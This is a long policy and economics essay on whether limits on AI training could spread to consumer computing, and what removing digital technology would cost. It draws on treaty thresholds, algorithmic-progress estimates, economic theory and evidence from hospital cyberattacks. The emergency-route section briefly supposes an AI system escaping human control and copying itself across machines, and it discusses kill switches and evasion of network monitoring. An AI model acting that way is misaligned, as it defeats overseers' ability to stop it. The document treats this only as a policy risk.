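# The costs of rolling back digital technology, weighed against the risk from AI

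## How limits on AI could lead to limits on ordinary computing

Most proposals to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) cover only a small part of the world's computers, the data centres of specialised chips where companies train their largest models. Hospital records, shipping software and social media run largely on other machines. People disagree about whether a limit on AI could stay that narrow. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so a rule that starts with data centres might have to cover smaller and smaller machines to keep working, and eventually the computers in homes and offices. Hardly anyone proposes going that far, but the cost of doing so matters to the debate because restraining AI could, at the extreme, require it.

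A restraint policy here means any rule that slows, caps or halts the development of more capable AI. A rollback removes or curtails digital technology that people already use. A halt on new models withholds benefits that nobody has yet enjoyed, while a rollback takes away things that hospitals, firms and households depend on. Measuring that loss requires a counterfactual, the world that would exist without the technology after people have adapted to its absence. For example, a clinic that loses its computers goes back to paper, hires clerks and works more slowly, and the loss is the difference between that clinic and the present one.

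Rollbacks vary enormously in reach. The scale below has four levels, and each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large AI training | A treaty forbids new training runs above a set size |
| 2 | AI chips and AI services | Companies switch off their chatbots, and inspectors confirm that the AI chips have no power |
| 3 | Powerful general hardware, including consumer graphics cards | Shops stop selling gaming cards, and owners hand in the ones they have |
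| 4 | Networked computing in general | A hospital disconnects its record system and orders blood tests on paper |

Level 1 takes away nothing that people use today. Level 3 is the first level at which the rules apply inside private homes.

The argument uses four quantities. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip from 2023 to 2025 that performs about 990 trillion FLOP a second. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. The value of a statistical life is the amount a society pays to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in US policy.

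### What proponents of restraint ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the stricter proposals and includes the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They propose a halt that could last decades.

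Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are low by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025.

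To enforce the ban, governments would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites under inspection. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold is based on the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. The threshold also depends on what inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Clusters of 16 would already be hard to find, and they accept that the threshold may have to come down to eight.

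Ordinary users would notice little of this. Existing chatbots would stay in service, and uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars would be exempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, that a ban "doesn't need to affect the average person" and that few people keep dozens of top AI chips at home. However, the draft holds level 2 in reserve. If inspectors could not establish what the chips in a data centre were doing, the operator would have to power them off, and if governments could not track new chips, factories would have to stop making them.

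Other proposals are looser. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes starting with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. The 2026 calls to pace AI development are among the mildest. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It outlines legislation that would subject the leading laboratories to outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

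### How the limit shrinks

MIRI's drafters would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computing power as a proxy. This proxy becomes less reliable over time, because with better training methods and data, a model that once needed a large cluster can be trained on a smaller one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given capability had fallen by a factor of about 3 each year, and MIRI uses that figure.

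If a dangerous model needs a third of the computing it needed a year ago, a cluster a third of the size can train it in the same time, and inspectors must look for clusters that small to have the same assurance as before. A limit of N chips therefore has to fall to N/r^t after t years, where r is the yearly gain in efficiency. If N is 16 and r is 3, the limit falls to 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, by which time governments would have to monitor single chips. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a typical home computer has between 0.1 and 0.33 H100-equivalents. The limit would fall through that range between 3.5 and 4.6 years after it was set. The draft dates from November 2025, so the first of those years has already passed.

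The arithmetic shows how fast the limit moves, but not when a home computer becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms and wanted a buffer. After three and a half years of threefold yearly gains, a strong home computer running for two years could train a model about as capable as a 10^24 FLOP model of 2025. If danger began only at 10^27 FLOP, where Aguirre would put the cap, that computer would need a further thousandfold gain, which would take another 6.3 years at the same rate. The length of the buffer is unknown because nobody knows where danger begins.

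Cheaper hardware has the same effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. A limit stated in H100-equivalents doesn't change when chips get cheaper, but more people can afford to break it. If this trend and the threefold gain both continued, the equipment for a given capability would cost $500,000 at the start, about $112,000 after one year, $25,000 after two and $5,600 after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines the threefold gain with a slower hardware trend of 1.3 times a year and still concludes that the amount of monitored computing must grow or be large from the start. Aguirre, who works outside MIRI, concedes that even under the looser cap, the rules would catch smaller clusters "or even individual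 GPUs", the graphics processors used for both games and AI, as chips improve.

Everything here depends on r, and estimates of r differ by more than a factor of ten. The most recent review, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), pools four estimates. One is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of better hardware, this estimate is 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

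Studies that compare whole models tend to give higher estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, and their main method gives a factor of about 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published figures and gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Aaron Scher, who is listed first on the MIRI draft, now thinks that 3 is too low. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher tracked the least computing needed to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. The median result was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

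| Yearly gain (r) | Basis | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the limit equals a strong home computer (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2024 estimate, used by MIRI | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 3.22 | Price-based estimate in the October 2026 review | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.7 |
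| 20 | Scher's overall estimate | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.3 |

The high figures deserve some caution. In Scher's main data, the rates for individual levels of ability range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests a lot of noise, and Epoch AI calls the evidence behind all such estimates "pretty shoddy". Scher does measure the right thing here, which is how quickly others can reach a known level of ability with less computing. But some of that catching up relies on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Under a ban that worked, nobody would train larger models to distill from. Distillation could still reduce the computing needed for today's abilities, but it could not make small models better than the best existing ones.

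A cap on training might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the move to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains behave like this, they are smaller on small machines and stop growing once developers can no longer scale up. But the experiments ended at 10^18 FLOP, so the claim about large models rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Improving data is another source of progress, and a limit on the size of training runs would do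 little to prevent it.

A rate near 3 seems a fair guess with a working cap, and closer to 10 without one. Even at a rate of 2, the limit falls to the level of a strong home computer in under six years.

One more step, to level 4, could turn a rule about AI chips into a rule about the internet. The MIRI draft counts chips in different places as one cluster only if fast connections link them or they work on the same task, and its speed criterion of 25 gigabits a second is beyond any ordinary home connection. Researchers are working on methods that spread a training run across many small sites. If slow links became good enough for this, a government could no longer rely on the size of each machine and would have to look at the traffic between them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that internet service providers could search for data transfers that look like distributed training,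 but grants that competent adversaries might evade the search. This would be surveillance of the network, well short of shutting it down.

### Restricting research instead of computers

Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked. To stop the trend, their draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

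The aim of the research ban is to bring r in the formula down to 1, but it would be useful even if it only partly worked. If it cut r from 3 to 1.5, the limit would take about 9.5 years to reach a strong home computer, instead of 3.5. At 1.2 it would take 21 years. The ban should therefore be judged by how much it could slow progress and for how long, and a few violations would not be enough to show that it had failed.

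Restrictions on AI research would be easier to enforce because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and reward whistleblowers. Most researchers want a legal career, and a ban on funding and publication would remove much of the reason to do the work. The treaty's cap on training would also help, because ideas that look good in small experiments often work less well at scale, and nobody could legally run the large experiments needed to find out which ones succeed.

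But experiments below 10^22 FLOP would still require no permission, and a run just under that limit is 10,000 times larger than the largest experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with commonly available hardware could pursue an entirely different approach to machine intelligence without attracting notice. Progress also comes in jumps. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A secret discovery of that size would lower a safe limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2, and inspectors would have no warning.

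States are a harder problem than hobbyists. Barnett, who is also a co-author of the draft, expects that governments unwilling to open their military data centres to inspectors would also refuse to open their classified research programmes, and a country with no such programme would struggle to prove that it had none. Researchers could also move to places that refuse inspection. Yet Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months needs some limit on research, because improvements in algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective.

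Such limits have precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Cryptography is perhaps the closest parallel, since it too consists of mathematical ideas that run on ordinary computers. Until 1996, the United States used its arms export rules to hold back private work on it. Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt such a rule, not whether it will achieve its purpose.

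AI systems that do research are the most serious threat to the plan, because interviews and employment records work only on people. According to Barnett, restrictions aimed at human researchers become far less effective once a model can improve training methods by itself. MIRI wrote in its draft that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now, since by late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of their research. A treaty signed now would have to monitor what existing models do as well as what developers train, which the drafters consider much harder.

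A research ban could probably gain several years if governments imposed it before capable research models had spread widely. It looks much less reliable over decades, the period MIRI has in mind. If it failed, governments could either extend the limits to consumer hardware or let them lapse and accept the risk. Moving from level 1 to level 3 would take a new political decision at each step, and some of the strongest advocates of a halt already say they would not want the last step.

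### The emergency route

Ordinary computing could also be restricted quickly after an accident. For example, people might lose control of an AI system while copies of it were running on machines whose owners did not know or did not care. Yudkowsky and Soares propose preparing for a crisis with kill switches in AI chips and shutdown procedures for large data centres. They describe this as a fairly cheap precaution that would not solve the problem alone, since there might be no warning.

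Switches of that kind work only where the dangerous model is. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government that wanted to stop such a model would therefore have to extend its controls to small clusters. If the model could also run on consumer hardware and copy itself between machines, the government would, by the same reasoning, have to go on to level 3 and then to the network itself.

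This route does not depend on any yearly rate of progress, and it skips the political steps of the gradual route. It would also leave no time to build replacements, so the damage would be more like that from a very large outage than from a planned withdrawal.

### Two uses of the comparison

Critics of restraint can cite the harm a rollback would do as a reason to oppose even early limits on AI. If limits on training must eventually become limits on home computers, then anyone who signs the first treaty accepts part of the harm done by the last one. The size of that part depends on how likely the early limits are to lead to a rollback. If a cap has a one in ten chance of ending in a rollback, a tenth of the rollback's harm should be added to whatever harm the cap does directly. It is too uncertain whether the research ban will hold to count all of the rollback's harm, as if the rollback were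 certain, or to count none of it, as if the ban were sure to hold.

Proponents can use the same figure as an upper bound. If a level 4 rollback would be worth its cost for a given cut in extinction risk, then a level 1 treaty that achieved the same cut at a small fraction of the cost would be well worth it. But a rollback that costs more than it is worth does not weaken the case for a modest cap. The argument also assumes that the two policies give the same protection. If better algorithms make a cap on training ineffective after five years, the cap reduces risk by less than the rollback would, and a fair comparison has to account for that difference.

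## How economists price the removal of a technology

Both arguments depend on an estimate of the harm a rollback would do. No country has ever given up its computers, so economists would have to base that estimate on other cases. They can add up what it would cost to do the same work by older means, or start from a technology's share of the economy and ask how easily people could replace that technology.

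### Social savings

Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, developed the first approach in the early 1960s to test the belief that railways had been indispensable to American growth. He asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same freight without them. The difference between that sum and the actual cost is the social saving:

social saving = (unit cost by the next best means − unit cost with the technology) × quantity

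Fogel's next best alternatives to railroads were boats and wagons. Wagons were so expensive that farming would have paid only within about 40 miles of navigable water, but that area still included 76% of the farmland of 1890, according to an account in National Review. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* reports that he put the total saving from railroads at no more than 5% of gross national product. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* draws the lesson that people easily overstate the benefits of new things.

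One objection to Fogel's formula is that it holds the quantity fixed, although people would buy less of a service at a higher price. Suppose a service takes 5% of national income and the alternative costs five times as much. The social saving is then 4 × 5%, or 20% of national income. But if people cut their purchases by 80%, so that they spent the same total as before, the loss would be 5% × ln 5, or about 8%. This smaller figure is the loss of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Fogel's formula gives an upper bound on this direct loss. Leunig compares the two measures in a review of the literature on social savings.

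Historians also disagree about which world without railways to imagine. O'Brien points out that some of them priced the replacement of the railways in a single year, with everything else unchanged. To measure what railways did for growth, they would have needed to imagine an economy that had developed differently from the start. Fogel's definition falls between the two. He included canals abandoned by 1890 and considered adding 5,000 miles of new ones. A country that had never had railways could have dug the new canals over several decades, but one that lost its railways in 1890 would have had to wait for them. Rolling back computing is much more like suddenly losing the railways than never having had them.

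The most damaging objection to the formula is that it covers only the cost of transport. A recent re-estimate, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises, also counts the gains when cheaper transport allowed firms across the country to expand. It finds that without the railways, American productivity in 1890 would have been 25% lower, a loss of about $3 billion a year. Earlier estimates were 3.2% and 2.7%. The railway companies received only 8% of the return to society on their capital, so their profits greatly understated the railways' value. Much of the 25% comes from population growth that the railways made possible. A rollback would not quickly reverse such growth, so the figure is probably too high for a loss over a few years.

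The economic historian Nicholas Crafts extended this work to computers. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), he compared steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860, electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929, and American information technology from 1974 to 2000. He used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker between additional equipment and better use of what a country already has. Steam added very little to British productivity until late in the Industrial Revolution, whereas information technology was making a relatively large contribution even before 1995. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more, sooner. In a later paper, *Social Savings As A Measure Of The Contribution Of A New Technology*, he returned to Fogel's measure as an alternative to growth accounting.

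As a fraction of national income, a technology's social saving equals its share of income multiplied by the proportional rise in cost without it. If computing services take 5% of national income and the fallback costs 40% more, the loss is 2% of national income. Economists have a general theorem with the same form.

### Hulten's theorem and where it fails

Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that when a small shock hits one part of an efficient economy, the percentage fall in GDP equals that part's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by the size of the shock. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, GDP falls by 0.02%. The loss depends only on these two numbers, not on how many industries use oil or how hard it is to replace. This is because firms in a competitive economy buy an input until the last unit is worth its price to them, so losing that unit costs its price,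 wherever in the supply chain the loss occurs.

This reasoning applies only to the loss of the last few units. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare Walmart and electricity, each of which has sales of about 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that shocks of equal size to the two would do equal damage. That may be true of a 1% shock, but if Walmart closed, people could shop elsewhere, whereas if the power stations closed, most other businesses would close too. Each unit of electricity lost is worth more than the one before, because firms give up the least valuable uses first.

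The correction also requires knowing how much the input's share of spending changes. When buyers cannot easily replace something scarce, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so its share goes up. Baqaee and Farhi show that averaging the shares before and after the shock gives a better estimate. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) gives oil's share of world GDP as 2% in 1972 and almost 8% in 1980. With the correction, the estimated cost of the 1970s oil shocks rises from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

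Hulten's theorem also assumes that businesses shrink smoothly and that prices reflect costs. In Belgian data that Baqaee describes, manufacturers' unit costs rose by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers that disappeared, and the effect was still there three years later. Under the theorem, that effect would be zero. The theorem also works poorly for digital services, because many of them are free. A free online map's only sales are advertising, so its share of GDP is a poor measure of its value. Economists instead ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up.

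### A worked example

A standard formula shows how much the ease of replacement matters. It assumes that a country makes its output from two inputs, computing and everything else. Let s be computing's initial share of spending, and q the fraction of computing that remains after a cut. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the other input can replace it. A value near zero means hardly at all, and the higher the value, the easier the replacement. Output as a fraction of its former level is then

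Y = [s × q^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes Y = q^s.

If an input with a 5% share is cut by 80%, then s = 0.05 and q = 0.2. With σ = 0.2, the inner exponent is −0.8/0.2 = −4, and 0.2^−4 = 625. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 31.25, and adding 0.95 gives 32.2. The outer exponent is 0.2/−0.8 = −0.25, and 32.2^−0.25 = 0.42, so output falls by 58%.

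| σ | q^((σ−1)/σ) | Value in the brackets | Outer exponent | Y | Fall in output | Input's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.972 | 2 | 0.945 | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.923 | 7.7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.833 | 16.7% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 625 | 32.2 | −0.25 | 0.420 | 58% | 97% |

Hulten's theorem suggests multiplying the share by the shock, which gives a loss of 5% × 80% = 4%. That would be correct only if the other input were a perfect substitute. If it could not substitute at all (σ = 0), output would fall by the full 80%. A 1% cut would lower output by about 0.05% in every row of the table, so evidence from small disturbances cannot show which row applies to a large one.

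*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recommends checking the spending shares a model implies, shown here in the last column, before believing its losses. At σ = 0.2, the remaining fifth of the input would absorb 97% of all spending. That is hard to believe for computing, since people would look for other ways to do the work long before they paid that much. The 58% loss is better read as a warning about the first weeks, before people have had time to look.

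### Germany without Russian gas

Economists had a rare chance to test this kind of reasoning when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany was then getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. Less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that losing all Russian energy would lower German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. They assumed Germany would still be short of 30% of its gas after finding other suppliers and burning more coal for electricity. A detailed model with 40 countries and 30 industries gave a loss of 0.2–0.3%. The two-input formula, with an elasticity of only 0.1, gave 2.2%. The economists added a margin for effects that neither model covered.

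Many people thought this was reckless. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted "to destroy our entire economy", and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%. Much of the argument was about cascades, in which a lack of gas would stop the glassworks, then the makers of medicine bottles, then the hospitals.

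Russia began to cut deliveries in June 2022 and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Moll and colleagues report that extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 percentage points of this. Germans also used 20% less gas than usual, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%, and stored some of what they saved. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but the losses did not cascade through other industries, which declined only slightly.

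Substitution often happened outside the factory that had lost its gas. BASF made less ammonia at its main German site and imported more, including from its own American plants. An engineer may be right that a process cannot run without gas, but the economy can still buy the product elsewhere or make less of it. The same applies to a laboratory machine that cannot run without software.

Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, disputes that the cost was small. Krebs, who had predicted a loss of up to 12% if gas ran short, argues that flat GDP is weak evidence of a small cost because forecasters had expected strong growth in 2022. After one year, output was 4.3% and real wages were 3.4% below pre-invasion forecasts. He puts the cost at about €100 billion. He is right to compare output with what was expected, and Moll and colleagues accept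 that observed GDP is not directly comparable with their forecast. But the 4.3% includes the war's other effects on the German economy, such as uncertainty and higher interest rates. The cost of losing the gas was probably closer to the forecast by Moll and colleagues than to 12%.

Even if gas explained all of the 4.3%, the two-input formula would imply an elasticity of about 0.04, given that gas had a 1% share of spending and its consumption fell by 20%. With an elasticity of zero, the loss would have been 20%. So a very small ability to substitute greatly reduces the loss, at least when the cut is modest. But for an 80% cut to an input with a 5% share, an elasticity of 0.04 gives a loss of 77%, almost as bad as with no substitution. The German result is therefore encouraging about a partial withdrawal of computing, but it is much weaker evidence about a nearly complete one.

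It also depended on prices. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecasts were right but points out that they assume governments leave price signals intact. Germany did so by paying households a lump sum based on their past consumption, so they still faced the full market price for each extra unit of gas. A rollback that banned whole classes of machine would have no such price signal. Unless owners could trade permits, some of the remaining computers would stay in offices that barely needed them while a hospital went without.

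### How losses change with time

Economists expect substitution to become easier over time, because people can retrain and replace equipment. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of about 2,000 estimates of how energy demand responds to price. On average, a 1% price rise cut demand by 0.19% within a year and by 0.52% in the longer run, nearly three times as much. If the elasticity in the worked example tripled from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss would fall from 58% to 13%. Nobody has a comparable survey for computing, but a change of that size would affect the estimated loss more than most disputes about computing's share of GDP.

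Germany fared much better in the first winter than in the years since. According to ZEW's *Part of Industrial Base Lost Due to Energy Crisis*, output in energy-intensive industries was still almost 20% below its 2022 level in spring 2025, and the loss may be permanent. Official figures in Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* show that their output fell 15.2% between February 2022 and March 2026, compared with 9.5% for industry as a whole. Gas cannot explain all of this decline, but the factories clearly did not adjust to losing it and recover, and Germany adapted largely by importing the goods they no longer made.

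Long-run losses can exceed short-run ones. Baqaee describes a model of a US trade war in which consumption falls by 0.6% if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed, and by 2.6% once it has had time to shrink. A rollback could have a similar effect if it made new equipment more expensive to design and build.

Imports would not help in a worldwide rollback, because every country would be short of the same thing. Reserves also matter. In 2026 the war with Iran caused the largest physical disruption of energy supplies in history, yet growth slowed only modestly. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Crude Calculations*, attributes this partly to luck, because the oil market had been heading for a surplus, and partly to planning by the advanced economies. Countries have no similar reserve of clerks who could take over the work of computers.

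### Outage evidence and adoption evidence

Most measurements of what digital systems are worth come from studying either outages or adoption. Outage evidence shows what happens when a working system suddenly fails, for example when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's records. Adoption evidence shows what changed when an organisation first introduced a system. Crafts's growth accounting is adoption evidence for a whole country.

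An outage shows how much people depend on a system with their current staff and habits. Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by 365 usually overstates the long-run annual cost of removing the system permanently, because nobody has adapted yet. The staff may never have filled in a paper form, and it makes no sense to hire clerks for a failure that will be over in a week. But some costs of a rollback do not appear in an outage, because a firm can postpone work for a few days and catch up later, or send customers to a competitor whose computers still run. It could do neither if everyone lost their computers for good.

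Adoption studies have the opposite weakness. When a company installed its first computers, it still had its clerks and filing cabinets, so the study measures the gain over a working paper system. Since then the clerks have retired and the company has taken on work that paper could not handle. Removing the computers now would cost more than installing them gained, at least until the company had rebuilt the old system, and perhaps permanently if its business had grown around the new one. These studies can also overstate the cost of removal, because the organisations with the most to gain tend to adopt first.

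Outage evidence is most useful for estimating the initial loss from a rollback, and adoption evidence gives a rough minimum for the loss that remains after people have rebuilt their fallbacks. Neither shows how long the rebuilding would take. If, for example, output fell by 58% at first, the long-run loss was 13%, and the gap between them halved every year, the losses over ten years would add up to about 1.9 years of output. Extrapolating from the outage alone would give 5.8 years, and using only the long-run figure would give 1.3. If the gap took three years to halve, the ten-year total would be about 3 years.

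The cost of an emergency rollback would start near the outage figure. It could start much closer to the long-run figure if a government announced the withdrawal years ahead and had hospitals and firms train people for it, but the government would have to pay for that training while the computers were still running.

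## Healthcare without its computers

Researchers have studied how patient deaths change both when hospitals lose their computers and when they adopt them. Between 2016 and 2021, criminals attacked more than 160 American hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation out of its own computers until it pays, and economists have counted the deaths that followed. Other researchers compared death rates before and after hospitals moved from paper to electronic records. The results look contradictory. Losing the computers overnight seems to raise deaths among patients already in the hospital by about a third, yet adopting electronic records seems to have lowered deaths by only about 5%.

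### What could take the computers' place

A doctor can write a prescription by hand, but a CT scanner cannot produce an image without a computer. The table sorts a hospital's main uses of computing by how well older methods could replace them.

| Function | Fallback | How replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Paper claims and clerks | At a cost |
| Records and drug orders | Paper charts, handwritten orders, more pharmacists | Mostly at a cost |
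| Blood supply | Handwritten stock lists, matching by hand | At a cost |
| Laboratory results | Manual tests, messengers, telephones | With worse results |
| Radiotherapy planning | Doses worked out by hand from X-ray films | With worse results |
| Implanted devices | Simple pacemakers without software | With worse results |
| CT and MRI images | Plain X-rays, exploratory surgery | Irreplaceable |

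Hospital cyberattacks have shown much of what goes wrong when healthcare loses its computers. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 316 reports of harm to patients, 132 from 59 published studies and the rest from Reddit posts. The reports show how patients come to harm but not how often, and nobody has verified the Reddit posts.

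Without electronic records, staff mostly lose information they would otherwise check automatically. If nobody notes a patient's allergy on admission, the ward is unlikely to discover it later. A surgeon might not learn that an elderly patient with a fracture is taking a blood thinner. In one study of hip fractures, the share of patients who developed pressure ulcers rose from 2.1% before a cyberattack to 3.1% afterwards. Hospitals ran on paper for most of their history, so trained staff could prevent many of these errors. But they would need more time per patient and would still miss some drug interactions that software catches.

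During a cyberattack, laboratories can usually still test blood but struggle to report the results. One staff member wrote that results for troponin, a protein that reveals a heart attack, came four hours late, and laboratory workers described more specimens with the wrong name or case number. O'Grady recounts in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting* that the laboratory that screens newborns in Ireland for rare diseases lost its information system in May 2021, when the health service switched off all its computers. Messengers and paper slips could replace the network, but the analysers would be harder to replace because they contain computers too. A laboratory that went back to manual chemistry would do far fewer tests.

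Blood banks also used paper labels for decades, so the danger lies in the changeover back to paper. Straw and colleagues cite reports that a 2024 cyberattack on a British laboratory company led to one confirmed death and to 170 incidents of harm through cancelled transfusions and operations. Billing is the easiest function to replace, though a hospital that cannot send bills soon runs short of cash.

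Cancer treatment depends much more on calculation. A radiotherapy planning system uses scans to work out how to aim beams so that they overlap on the tumour and spare the tissue around it. Departments have largely given up paper because the image files are so large, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*, an account of the Irish attack. Before computers, physicists calculated doses by hand for broad, simple beams, which damaged more healthy tissue. Few departments could do this now. When an attack on a supplier's cloud storage reached Yale New Haven Health, more than 200 cancer patients went without treatment there for over a week, and it had to transfer patients to other hospitals, according to the *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes another clinic where a few patients waited two weeks to start treatment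 while physicists rebuilt a temporary planning system.

Chemotherapy needs less computing, but infusion visits at one cancer centre still fell by 63% at first. Doctors there ranked patients by how close they were to organ failure and how fast their pain was getting worse. Clinicians elsewhere reconstructed doses from memory.

A pacemaker has its own processor and battery and needs no network, so a rollback would not stop the ones already in patients. But doctors need an external computer to adjust a pacemaker, and factories need chips to make its replacement when the battery runs down. The pacemakers of the early 1960s, which had no software, kept people alive but served them less well than modern ones because they fired at a fixed rate whatever the patient was doing.

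CT and MRI have no manual equivalent. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body along many lines, and a computer calculates the density at each point from these measurements. For a single slice of 512 by 512 points, it has to find 262,144 unknown values. MRI picks up radio signals, which a computer has to turn into an image using a Fourier transform. Once the image exists, a technician can print it on film and carry it to the ward, as hospitals did in the 1980s.

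Whether hospitals lose imaging therefore depends on how a government writes the rule. Level 4 curtails networked computing, and a scanner with its own console does not need a network. Level 3 could be a greater threat, because many modern scanners and planning systems use powerful graphics processors. Exempting this equipment would weaken the policy only slightly, since hospitals are few, easy to inspect and already licensed. Imaging is likely to disappear only if the rollback happens too fast to include exemptions, or lasts so long that nobody can build new scanners.

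### When the computers fail overnight

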